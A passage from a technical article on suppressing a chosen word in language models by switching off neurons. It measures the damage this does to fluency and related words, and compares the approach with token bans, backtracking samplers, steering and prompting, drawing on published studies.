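A backup that now promotes "coffee" should be switched off. A counterweight, or suppression neuron, that now suppresses the word less should stay on, because it may still be lowering the word's probability a little. The right choice for a neuron can change. Switching off neuron 7088, for example, would help the correct answer before the core is altered but hurt it after a full swap. A researcher therefore has to measure the direction of each neuron's effect again after every ablation.

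For the same reason, adding up the effects of switching off single neurons doesn't predict the effect of switching them all off. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues found that altering both core neurons in Mistral changed the counterweights' contributions by more than the sum of the separate changes, at least at the smaller doses. In Gemma, the joint effect at a full swap was slightly less than the sum.

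Searching the intact model more carefully won't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. The two differ only once the first set is off. The team therefore scored each remaining component by

growth = (size of its effect with the first set off) − (size of its effect with the first set on)

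A head that changes the output by 0.1 before the ablation and by 1.1 after it has a growth score of 1.0. On the name task, this score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Comparing gradient scores before and after the ablation did almost as well, at 0.938. The gradient result is encouraging for work on neurons, which are too numerous to test one by one.

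The method's results were weaker elsewhere. Across four kinds of behaviour, growth scores correlated with the amount of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The experiments used attention heads, so they don't show how well the method finds backup neurons.

To block a word, a researcher can combine these ideas in a repeated search:

1. Rank the neurons by how much they promote the word, and switch off the top group together.
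2. Measure the blocking rate and the damage to unrelated text.
3. With that group still off, score the remaining neurons again on the prompts where the word survived. Include attention heads if the model seems to be copying.
4. Add the components that now promote the word most, giving preference to those whose effect has grown.
5. Restore earlier choices one at a time, and leave on any that no longer make a difference.
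6. Repeat from step 2.

Choosing components by how much their effect grew, as in step 4, may limit side effects. When Gong and colleagues instead removed eight heads chosen for their large effects after the first ablation, predictions on unrelated text changed more than three times as much as when they chose heads by growth. A component with a large effect both before and after the ablation is more likely to matter for all of the model's predictions.

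The search should stop when switching off more neurons does more damage than the extra blocking is worth. Suppose each round switches off 20 more neurons and the researcher tests the result on 200 prompts that used to produce "coffee".

| Neurons off | Blocking rate | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 0.3 |
| 40 | 78% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 84% | 1.1 |
| 80 | 85% | 3.0 |

The second round is worthwhile because it blocks the word in 46 more texts and does little damage. The third blocks it in 12 more but adds three times as much damage as the second, so whether to include it depends on how important it is to avoid the word. The fourth blocks it in only two more, which could be chance, and nearly triples the total damage. The researcher should stop at 40 or 60 neurons and then test that set on new prompts.

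## Costs to fluency and unrelated text

Whether to switch off another round of neurons depends on the damage it does, and a single perplexity figure is a poor measure of that damage. Switching off the neurons for "coffee" can harm a model in three ways. Its sentences can stop making sense or repeat. It can get worse at other tasks, such as answering exam questions, while its sentences still read well. It can also start to avoid or overuse related words, such as "tea" or "breakfast". Each of these harms can occur without the other two, so each needs to be measured separately.

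### Measuring the damage

| Damage | Measure | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken text | Perplexity | Human-written text without the target word |
| Broken text | Repetition | The model's own outputs |
| Lost ability | Task accuracy | Standard tests and questions on nearby subjects |
| Changes to related words | Change in the next-token distribution | Places where the target word or a related one could come next |

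For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln P(token) over the text) / T)

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The test text should not contain the target word, because perplexity rises when any word in the text becomes less probable, even if the researcher intended that. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 10 and contains "coffee" five times, each time with a probability of 0.60. If an ablation lowers those five probabilities to one in a million and changes nothing else, the perplexity rises to about 19. A weaker ablation that lowers them to 0.12 raises it only to 10.8, so a researcher who used this passage to measure damage would reject the better method.

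A test that leaves out all text about coffee would not show whether the model still understands such text. A researcher can instead keep these passages and exclude only the tokens of the word "coffee" from the average. The tokens after the word still count, so the result shows whether the model can still read the word after being blocked from writing it.

Perplexity on human text also says little about long outputs. The human text puts the model back on track after every token, whereas in free generation one bad token leads to the next. Repetition is easy to measure in the model's own outputs:

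repetition = 1 − (different three-word sequences) / (all three-word sequences)

An output that loops, like the edited GPT-2 XL's repetition of a phrase from its refusal, has a repetition score close to 1. Ordinary text also repeats itself more as it gets longer, so the outputs before and after the ablation should be the same length. Perplexity under a second model is a poor substitute for this score, because each repetition in a loop is easy to predict.

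For related words, the most direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With P for the probabilities before the ablation and Q for those after it,

divergence = sum over all tokens of P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

Successful blocking also changes the distribution, so the researcher should first remove the target tokens from both distributions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In this example, only three words can come next.

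| | "coffee" | "tea" | "water" | Divergence without "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| The neuron promoted only "coffee" | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| The neuron promoted "tea" equally | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

In the second row, "tea" and "water" both become more likely but remain equally likely, so the divergence is zero. In the third row, the ablation suppresses "tea" along with "coffee".

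### Neurons that affect every word

The most obvious cause of damage is switching off polysemantic neurons, which have more than one role. For example, neuron 9005 in Gemma 2 2B promotes "wasn't" in some texts and "negative" in technical writing, so switching it off to block "wasn't" would also affect technical writing. Switching off some other neurons and dimensions causes wider damage because they influence the whole vocabulary.

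Stolfo and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is:

change in the logit of w = c × ln(frequency of w)

If c is 0.1 in some context, the logit of a token that is 1,000 times as common as another rises by 0.69 relative to the rarer token's, which doubles its odds against that token. Switching the neuron off halves those odds, and does so for every such pair in the vocabulary. A search for the neurons behind a common word could easily return one of these neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from word frequencies. Those frequencies are a sensible guess when the context gives little help.

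Switching off one of the entropy neurons described earlier causes damage that is harder to see. It seldom changes the model's top prediction, so greedy outputs may look the same while perplexity and sampled outputs change. Stolfo and colleagues also found that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a repeated passage. Without them, a model might get stuck in loops more easily, but this is a guess based on how the neurons work, and the team did not test it.

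The last layer's output vector has a similar bias toward common words. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions of this vector with extreme values on most inputs. They found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models, out of several thousand. They then set these dimensions to zero and had the models predict the next token of 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text.

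| Model | Dimensions set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens predicted before | Different tokens predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

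Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. In Pythia, Llama and Qwen, the damaged model used a wider vocabulary than the intact one because it no longer favored words like "the" and "in". More varied output can therefore be a sign of damage, and measuring repetition alone would not have revealed it here.

When Pythia predicted the words favoured by its 36 extreme dimensions, those dimensions contributed about as much to the words' logits as the other 5,084 combined. They promoted "the" even where the right word was "States", so the other dimensions had to outweigh them. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. OPT and Gemma relied very little on their extreme dimensions, and Stable LM fit neither pattern.

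Feed-forward neurons write to these dimensions, which are not themselves feed-forward neurons. If a last-layer neuron's write vector has a large entry for one of these dimensions, the neuron will affect common words everywhere, whatever else it promotes.

### A few units the model can't do without

In some models, removing three units is enough to destroy their ability to use language. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They call the outputs of all of a model's components "neurons", so the largest model has more than 1.1 billion.

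The team added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the neurons one by one, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, collapsed after three neurons were switched off. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.23 to about 22,400, and its scores on seven tests fell to zero. One of these tests has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 percent, and a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The paper's summary mentions a rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside the 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from Gemma 7B, which also collapsed after losing three neurons.

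Perplexity usually stayed near normal while the team zeroed the first few neurons, then jumped. Zeroing any one of them alone did little. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B fit this pattern, because the search stops at a tenfold rise and a gradual rise would have ended near 100. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception. The search needed 45 neurons and raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101.

Most of the critical neurons were entries in the output vectors of feed-forward blocks in the first and last layers. To block a word, a researcher would switch off hidden units instead, so the result does not transfer directly. However, Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single weight in a block's output matrix crippled a model. Each weight in that matrix belongs to one hidden neuron's write vector, so switching off that neuron would also remove the weight's effect.

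A search for "coffee" neurons is unlikely to include a critical set by chance, since zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. The critical neurons were the same for every text longer than ten tokens that the team tried, in five languages, and did not change after fine-tuning. A researcher can therefore find them once in each model and exclude them from every later list. Because the collapse is abrupt, zeroing 60 neurons may do a great deal of damage even if zeroing 20 or 40 does little, so it is worth measuring the effect of each set before using it.

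### Gender words and gender stereotypes

Damage to related words is harder to avoid, because the model may use the same neurons for the words a researcher wants to block and the words that should stay. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, studied this with gender. They asked whether switching off neurons could stop a model from continuing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", which relies on a stereotype, without stopping it from continuing "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she", which follows from the meaning of "sister".

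The researchers used integrated gradients to rank the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-7B, using prompts that asked for the gender of people described by a stereotype, such as "the nurturing person". They then set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero and tested the models on new prompts of both kinds. For each prompt, they compared the expected gender, the opposite gender, and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The table gives each answer's share of the three answers' combined probability in Llama.

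| Neurons off | Stereotype: expected | Stereotype: opposite | Stereotype: neutral | Factual: expected | Factual: opposite | Factual: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Zeroing 50 neurons largely worked on the stereotype prompts, where most of the share lost by the stereotyped answer went to neutral words. But it also cut the correct answer's share on factual prompts by 11.6 points, more than half the fall on stereotype prompts, and almost half of those points went to the wrong gender. The model had preferred the correct answer on every factual prompt, but now preferred a wrong or neutral answer on about one in ten. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed none of the shares by more than 0.02 points.

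Replacing activations with their means had a milder effect in Llama. Doing this to 50 neurons lowered the expected share by 6.1 points on stereotypes, the intended effect, and by 3.3 points on facts, a side effect. In Olmo, the same change lowered it by 13.9 points on stereotypes and 32.5 on facts, so the side effect was more than twice as large as the intended effect.

Veloso and Schütze also tried switching off only the neurons that appeared in the ranking for stereotypes and in no other. This didn't harm factual answers, but it didn't reduce the stereotypes either. With 50 of these neurons off, the stereotyped answer's share rose from 67.7 to 68.0 percent. Nearly all the earlier effect had come from neurons that the model also uses for factual gender.

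A further test shows how damage to related words can lead to broken text. The researchers switched off just five neurons in Olmo and gave it prompts that mostly call for a pronoun, with subjects like "the nurse". They took the ten most probable next tokens for each prompt and sorted them by part of speech.

| Part of speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pronoun | 308 | 130 |
| Verb, base form | 232 | 344 |
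| Adverb | 44 | 80 |
| Adjective | 35 | 48 |
| Verb ending in "-ing" | 3 | 16 |

Personal pronouns fell from 39 to 17 percent of the tokens counted, while verbs in their base form, which are ungrammatical after "The nurse is nice, isn't", rose from 30 to 44 percent. These are counts of words near the top of the list, so they don't measure how much probability the pronouns lost or how often Olmo would have written a verb. They do suggest that the five neurons promote pronouns in general. One Olmo neuron that the researchers examined separately has "they", "he" and "she" at the top of its vocabulary projection, and switching off a neuron like that to block "she" would suppress all three.

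The shares in the first table can't show this kind of damage because they compare only three answers with each other. If all three became less likely by the same proportion while verbs became more likely, the shares would stay the same. A researcher who blocks "coffee" and then compares it only with "tea" would miss the same kind of damage.

### Switching a neuron off only part of the time

If a neuron's activation is different for different subjects, it may be enough to switch it off only when the activation is typical of the target. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* calls this method NeuronLens. The researchers record a neuron's activations on texts about the target, compute their average μ and standard deviation σ, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation is between

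μ − τσ and μ + τσ

The method switches a neuron off only when its activation is within τ standard deviations of its average where the blocked word is likely. τ is usually 2.5, which covers almost 99 percent of a bell curve. Suppose the coffee neuron averages 3.0 where "coffee" is likely, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and stays near 2.0 elsewhere. The range is then 2.25 to 3.75, so the neuron keeps working in other text. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the range is 1.75 to 4.25, which includes 2.0, so the method switches the neuron off almost everywhere.

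The researchers tested this on models that sort texts into categories. They use "neurons" to mean the entries of a late layer's output vector, and they changed half of these at once in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when they targeted one category and the model also had to recognise the others.

| Model and texts | Target: always off | Target: off within range | Other categories: always off | Other categories: off within range |
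|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges removed the target almost as completely and always did less harm to the other categories. The improvement was large in GPT-2, but the method still badly damaged most of what it was supposed to preserve in Llama, probably because the ranges overlap more in that model.

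Llama could no longer recognise most of the neighbouring categories, but tests of fluency and general ability alone would have made the intervention look nearly harmless. With ranges, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.0 to about 8.0, compared with 11.6 to 12.8 when the neurons were always off. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 53 percent.

The same paper includes a test on single words, which is closer to blocking. For each word, the researchers used 400 passages to choose neurons and ranges in Llama and 100 to test whether the model still predicted the word.

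| Word | Target accuracy: always off | Target accuracy: within range | Similar words: always off | Similar words: within range | Perplexity: always off | Perplexity: within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | −94 | −95 | −10 | −7 | +2.67 | +0.91 |
| "she" | −96 | −97 | −21 | −15 | +1.80 | +0.68 |
| "they" | −50 | −61 | −40 | −9 | +2.80 | +0.67 |
| "does" | −95 | −92 | −17 | +15 | +1.48 | +0.55 |

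For "they", switching the neurons off completely hurt the other pronouns almost as much as the target, while using ranges suppressed "they" more and largely spared the rest. This is some of the best evidence that a range can separate one word from related words. But the model made only one prediction, at a fixed point in each passage, so the figures aren't blocking rates and don't show whether longer outputs would stay coherent.

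The researchers also tried a softer version, which sets an activation to zero at the centre of the range and lets through up to half of it at the edges. For encyclopedia entries in Llama, this lowered accuracy on the other categories by a plain average of about 19 points, compared with 66 for zeroing the whole range. But it also suppressed the target category less, lowering accuracy there by about 69 points on average instead of 99, and by under 25 for two of the 14 categories. The researchers present the softer version as the best of the methods they tried, and the reduced damage may justify the weaker suppression.

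### Choosing how many neurons to switch off

Adding neurons usually increases both blocking and damage, so there is rarely one best number. A researcher can still narrow the choice:

1. Set a limit for each kind of damage before running the test.
2. Try a series of settings, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 neurons, with more than one replacement value.
3. Plot blocking against damage for each setting, as in a layer sweep.
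4. Discard every setting that does more damage than another without blocking more.
5. From the settings within the limits, choose the one that blocks most, and test it again on new prompts.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives an example of the same procedure, but it varies the width of the range, τ, instead of the number of neurons. GPT-2 sorted news stories by topic, and the aim was to lower its accuracy on the target topic while keeping it high on the others.

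| τ | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.0% | 93.9% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 93.4% |
| 2.4 | 61.3% | 93.1% |
| 3.3 | 59.6% | 91.7% |
| 3.9 | 59.8% | 90.2% |
| 4.5 | 59.7% | 88.0% |

The settings in the last two rows can be ruled out first, because they suppress the target no better than a τ of 3.3 and do more harm to the other topics. The differences on the target are small enough to be noise, but the extra harm is clear.

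The choice among the remaining settings depends on how far accuracy on other topics may fall. If the limit is 1 point, the highest usable setting is 0.9, which leaves the target at 78.0 percent. A limit of 1.5 points allows 2.4, which lowers the target by nearly 17 more points, to 61.3 percent. Going on to 3.3 would lower accuracy on other topics by another 1.4 points and the target by only 1.6.

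A researcher who sets the limit on acceptable damage after seeing the results can justify almost any setting. The limit should depend on the intended use. A company that must keep a word out of its product for legal reasons can accept clumsier text than one that merely finds the word overused. The limit also has to be larger than the noise. If accuracy varies by half a point depending on which random neurons are switched off, a limit of 0.2 points can't distinguish damage from chance.

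A setting can pass a limit on one measure and fail badly on another, so one limit is not enough. All the range settings in Llama would have passed a perplexity limit of 1.5, including the one that caused a 66-point drop on neighbouring categories. In the gender test, a limit of two points on factual answers would have allowed Veloso and Schütze to zero ten neurons in Llama but not fifty. Zeroing ten lowered the expected answer's share on stereotype prompts by only four points.

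## Comparison with other ways of blocking words

Even if switching off a set of neurons stays within every limit on damage, it is worth doing only if a simpler method can't block the word. A program can forbid the word's tokens, back up and try again whenever the model writes the word, or tell the model not to use it. It can also push the residual stream away from a direction associated with the word. Researchers have tested all of these methods on actual words, but they have not done the same for switching off neurons.

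### Banning tokens

The most direct method changes the logits just before softmax. At every step, the program adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. A bias of minus infinity, known as logit masking, reduces the token's probability to zero, so the program can never choose it. A milder bias only makes the token less likely. A bias of −2.4 on " coffee" would lower its probability from 0.60 to 0.12, as switching off the coffee neuron did in the earlier illustration. But the bias applies at every position, while switching off the neuron has an effect only where the neuron would have been active. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, note that major hosted services document such controls, so users can apply a bias without access to the model's weights, but that a fixed bias can't adapt to the context.

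Masking a token always blocks it, but blocking a word this way requires masking all of its target tokens. Candussio and colleagues did this for forbidden words in an Italian word game. They reduced each word to its stem and banned every token that began with the stem or was a prefix of it. This removed an average of 469 tokens per card, out of about 262,000. One card had the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" ("what a misery"). Because "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, the program banned 2,171 tokens, including prepositions, articles and unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width").

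The damage grows with the length of the list. Paech and colleagues gave the first token of each banned phrase a bias of −100, so the model would virtually never choose it. With 8,000 banned patterns, another model's grade for the writing quality of Gemma 3 12B fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. The text was repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent.

Masking even a single token can spoil a sentence, because it removes the word without changing what led up to it. If "coffee" has a probability of 0.99, masking it makes every other token 100 times as likely, including tokens that make no sense there.

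### Backing up and trying again

A program can avoid banning harmless words by waiting until the model has written the whole forbidden word. It then returns to where the word began, makes the word's first token less likely at that position only, and samples again. If "catatonic" is forbidden, for example, the model can still write "cat".

Antislop, the sampler that Paech and colleagues built, works this way on words, phrases and patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". Its bans are adjustable. When it backs up, it changes the first token's probability to

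new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

and then rescales. The ban strength, s, runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a complete ban). A strength of 0.1 divides the probability by 10 before rescaling, which is the same as subtracting 2.3 from the logit, so it is about as strong as switching off the coffee neuron.

A partial ban allows the word when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model writes "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so the program writes "Tapestry" again. It ignores the violation from then on, which prevents an endless loop.

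Paech and colleagues tested whether a model using their sampler could still write a banned phrase when required, by asking for stories that had to include the phrase three times. A strength of 0.4 worked best, removing about 90 percent of the banned patterns from ordinary stories while still letting the model use a phrase when the prompt required it. At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern, even with a list of 8,000, and the quality score rose slightly.

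The main drawback is speed, because backing up wastes work. Throughput fell by 69 percent with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. These are worst cases, and a ban on one word should trigger far fewer retries. Models graded the quality, and the tests covered only creative writing, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of text.

To avoid the slowdown, the team also trained the bans into the model. Each training example is an unfinished text, such as a story that stops at "Once upon a time, Princess", paired with one token to avoid ("Elara") and several acceptable ones ("Nadia", "Freya"). Training raises the acceptable tokens' logits above the rejected one's by a set margin and then stops, while a penalty keeps the other logits close to their original values. In Gemma 3 12B, this removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned patterns and changed the quality score by at most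 about one point. DPO, the more common training method, removed 81 to 82 percent and lowered quality by 5 to 13 points.

Without the rule that stops training at the margin, suppression rose to 98 percent but quality fell to 20. The method did less well in Llama 3.3 70B, where suppression was only 66 percent. That model was prone to repetition, so the team trained only its unembedding matrix. Training of this kind is probably the closest alternative to deleting neurons, because both are permanent edits that leave the model running at normal speed.

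### Steering away from a word

Steering changes the residual stream itself. In its simplest form, the program subtracts a multiple of a chosen direction d at one layer:

new stream = old stream − α × d

Suppose the program subtracts αd after the last layer, where d is the unembedding vector of "coffee". Ignoring the final rescaling, each token's logit falls by α times the dot product of its unembedding vector with d. For example, if the vectors for "coffee" and "tea" both have length 4 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, then with α at 0.15 the logit for "coffee" falls by 0.15 × 16 = 2.4 and the logit for "tea" by 0.15 × 8 = 1.2. Steering of this kind therefore acts like a bias that also lowers the logits of words with similar vectors, even if nobody meant to block them. The effect of subtracting in an earlier layer is harder to predict, because later layers respond to the change.

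Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing the direction in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten topics that a string search could detect, including "coffee", "chess" and "San Francisco". Their 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that almost any topic could fit.

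Each method turned the residual stream into a list of interpretable features, increased the feature for the topic, and converted the list back. The logit lens uses the vocabulary's tokens as features and computes their values with the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. The team also tested SAE features, linear probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a topic) and steering vectors (the average difference between activations on texts with the topic and texts without it).

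They reported two measures:

- The *intervention success rate* is the share of outputs that mention the topic after the program strengthens its feature.
- The *coherence–intervention trade-off* is how far the quality of the text falls as the success rate rises. Llama 3.1 8B graded each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its grades correlated well with those of human raters.

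The logit lens and the tuned lens did best on these simple topics. With coherence within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. The other methods needed larger edits to reach reasonable success rates. At high strengths, every method produced repetitive text, such as a favourite song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga".

Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits to its activations. The outputs were only 30 tokens long, and prompting's success rate approached 100 percent with longer outputs. GPT-2 Small was not part of this comparison because it can't follow instructions.

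Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weak results for SAE features mainly to unreliable labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans, and strengthening it only sometimes produced the word. The SAE directions were also nearly at right angles to the two lenses' directions. The team suggests that SAE features may represent what the model has read, while the lenses represent what it will write next. This resembles the difference between neurons that fire on a word and neurons that promote it.

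The study measured how well each method makes a model mention a word, and removing a word may be harder. A strong enough intervention can make "coffee" more likely than any other word, but weakening one feature leaves in place everything else that promotes the word. The comparison also did not include individual neurons.

### The Taboo study

Candussio and colleagues used the game of Taboo to compare masking, backtracking, prompting and SAE steering. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words, and other players try to guess it. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and had two open models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write descriptions of up to 30 words. gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers.

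The prompt condition listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. The two decoding conditions were the stem-based token mask and a backtracking sampler that checked the stem of each finished word.

For steering, the researchers gave Gemma the sentence "The forbidden word is" in Italian, followed by each forbidden word. They took the SAE feature that responded most strongly to each word at layer 29 of 34, then averaged the directions of the features for all the forbidden words on a card. While Gemma wrote its description, the program pushed the residual stream away from this average. The prompt for the description did not mention the forbidden words in this condition.

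A description followed the rules if it contained neither the target word nor any form of a forbidden word.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Token mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | – | – |

The decoding constraints were even more reliable than these figures suggest. In Gemma, neither constraint let any forbidden words through. All the failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the banned list. The same omission explains most of the failures in gpt-oss-20b, where up to 17.5 percent of the constrained descriptions contained the target. Adding the target to the list should fix this. Backtracking missed a few forbidden words when gpt-oss-20b reasoned first,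 leaving exact violations in 1 percent of descriptions.

Steering had a modest effect. The share of Gemma's descriptions containing an exact forbidden word fell from 52.1 to 31.4 percent, a blocking rate of at most about 40 percent. The share whose only violation was a related form of a forbidden word barely changed, from 12.3 to 11.9 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions were useful. They gave each of Gemma's descriptions to a judge model and checked whether the target's first token was among the judge's ten most probable next tokens.

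| Condition | Gemma as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Token mask | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| SAE steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

With Gemma as the judge, steered descriptions made the target easier to guess than any others written under a constraint. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering leaves the model's associations with the target intact, while blocking words at the output makes descriptions less informative. A simpler explanation is that nearly a third of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word, and those words are on the card because they make guessing easy. The unconstrained descriptions, which broke the rules most often, were the easiest of all. A fairer comparison would count only descriptions that followed the rules.

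Steering did not rank first with the other judges. When gpt-oss-20b was the judge, it ranked below both decoding constraints. Human guessers identified the target from 38.1 percent of the descriptions written under decoding constraints, 31.0 percent of the steered ones and 23.4 percent of the prompted ones. These percentages imply that people saw only 29 steered descriptions and identified the target from nine, so the order could easily be due to chance. People identified the target from 85 to 95 percent of the descriptions that other people wrote.

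Steering also damaged the text in ways the guessing scores don't reflect. In the human test, 44.8 percent of the steered descriptions switched from Italian to another language, usually English, French or Spanish. Only 6.3 percent did so under decoding constraints, and none did with a prompt. Some descriptions were fluent but wrong, such as the steered description of semolina, which described a small, hard bump on the skin.

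The study tested SAE features rather than neurons, so the 55.7 percent is weak evidence of how well neuron ablation would work. The study is also a weak test of steering, because the researchers used a single layer and chose each feature because it responded when the model read the word. A feature that makes the model more likely to write the word might have worked better. Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can represent a concept clearly and still have little influence on the output.

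### Why instructions sometimes fail

Prompting did well in the Taboo study, where a model could describe a word in many ways, but it does worse when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for one word, such as "The capital of France is". Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the expected word with no ban, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

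The model broke the rule in 5 percent of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. A fitted curve summarises the trend:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

For a word with a P₀ of 0.60, like "coffee" in the earlier illustration, the curve gives a violation rate of about 22 percent. If switching off a neuron first lowered P₀ to 0.12, the curve would give about 7 percent, so combining the two methods might work better than either alone. This is only a guess, because the curve describes differences between prompts, not the effect of altering the model, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

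Rana compared prompts with similar values of P₀ to find out where the instruction fails. Successes and failures looked alike until layer 22 of 28. In the last six layers, the word's probability rose and then fell in successes, but kept rising in failures. When P₀ was at least 0.8, the final feed-forward block added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the final attention block subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The difference was therefore larger in the feed-forward block, which contains the neurons.

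Rana also replaced the late residual stream with its values from the run without the instruction. As expected, this made the forbidden word more likely when the instruction had worked, but it made the word less likely when the instruction had failed, so the instruction must have been promoting the word in some failures. Naming the word had raised its probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. The replacement changed the whole stream at once, so it does not show that particular neurons were responsible. The study covers only one model and one-word answers, which leave no room to rephrase.

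Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, looked for the parts of Llama 2 chat models that suppress a word when the prompt forbids it. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" in one word. The prompt forbade either the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer divided its odds by more than 1,000 on average.

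The team split the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the initial vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, and those of 32 feed-forward blocks. They scored each component by copying its output from the prompt that forbids "California" into the one that forbids "Florida":

score = log-odds of the right answer with the copied output − log-odds without it

A more negative score means that the component suppresses the forbidden word more strongly. Copying the top 35 components together (28 attention heads and seven feed-forward blocks) reproduced the full suppression. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34 components, so the number did not grow with model size.

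The 35 components worked in different ways. The top ten heads gave 20 percent of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with under 1 percent for the remaining heads, but one important head hardly attended to it. Some heads also suppressed words that nobody had forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model correctly answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 percent. After the researchers described the assistant as being "from California", the probability fell to 17.7 percent. Undoing the change this description caused in three of the heads and four feed-forward blocks restored the probability to 94.3 percent. Adding this kind of description also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no version that worked on the largest one.

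Wang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the ban had reduced the right answer's odds at least a hundredfold, so their findings show how suppression works but not how often it succeeds. They also copied each component's output without letting later components respond, and did not analyze the neurons in the feed-forward blocks separately.

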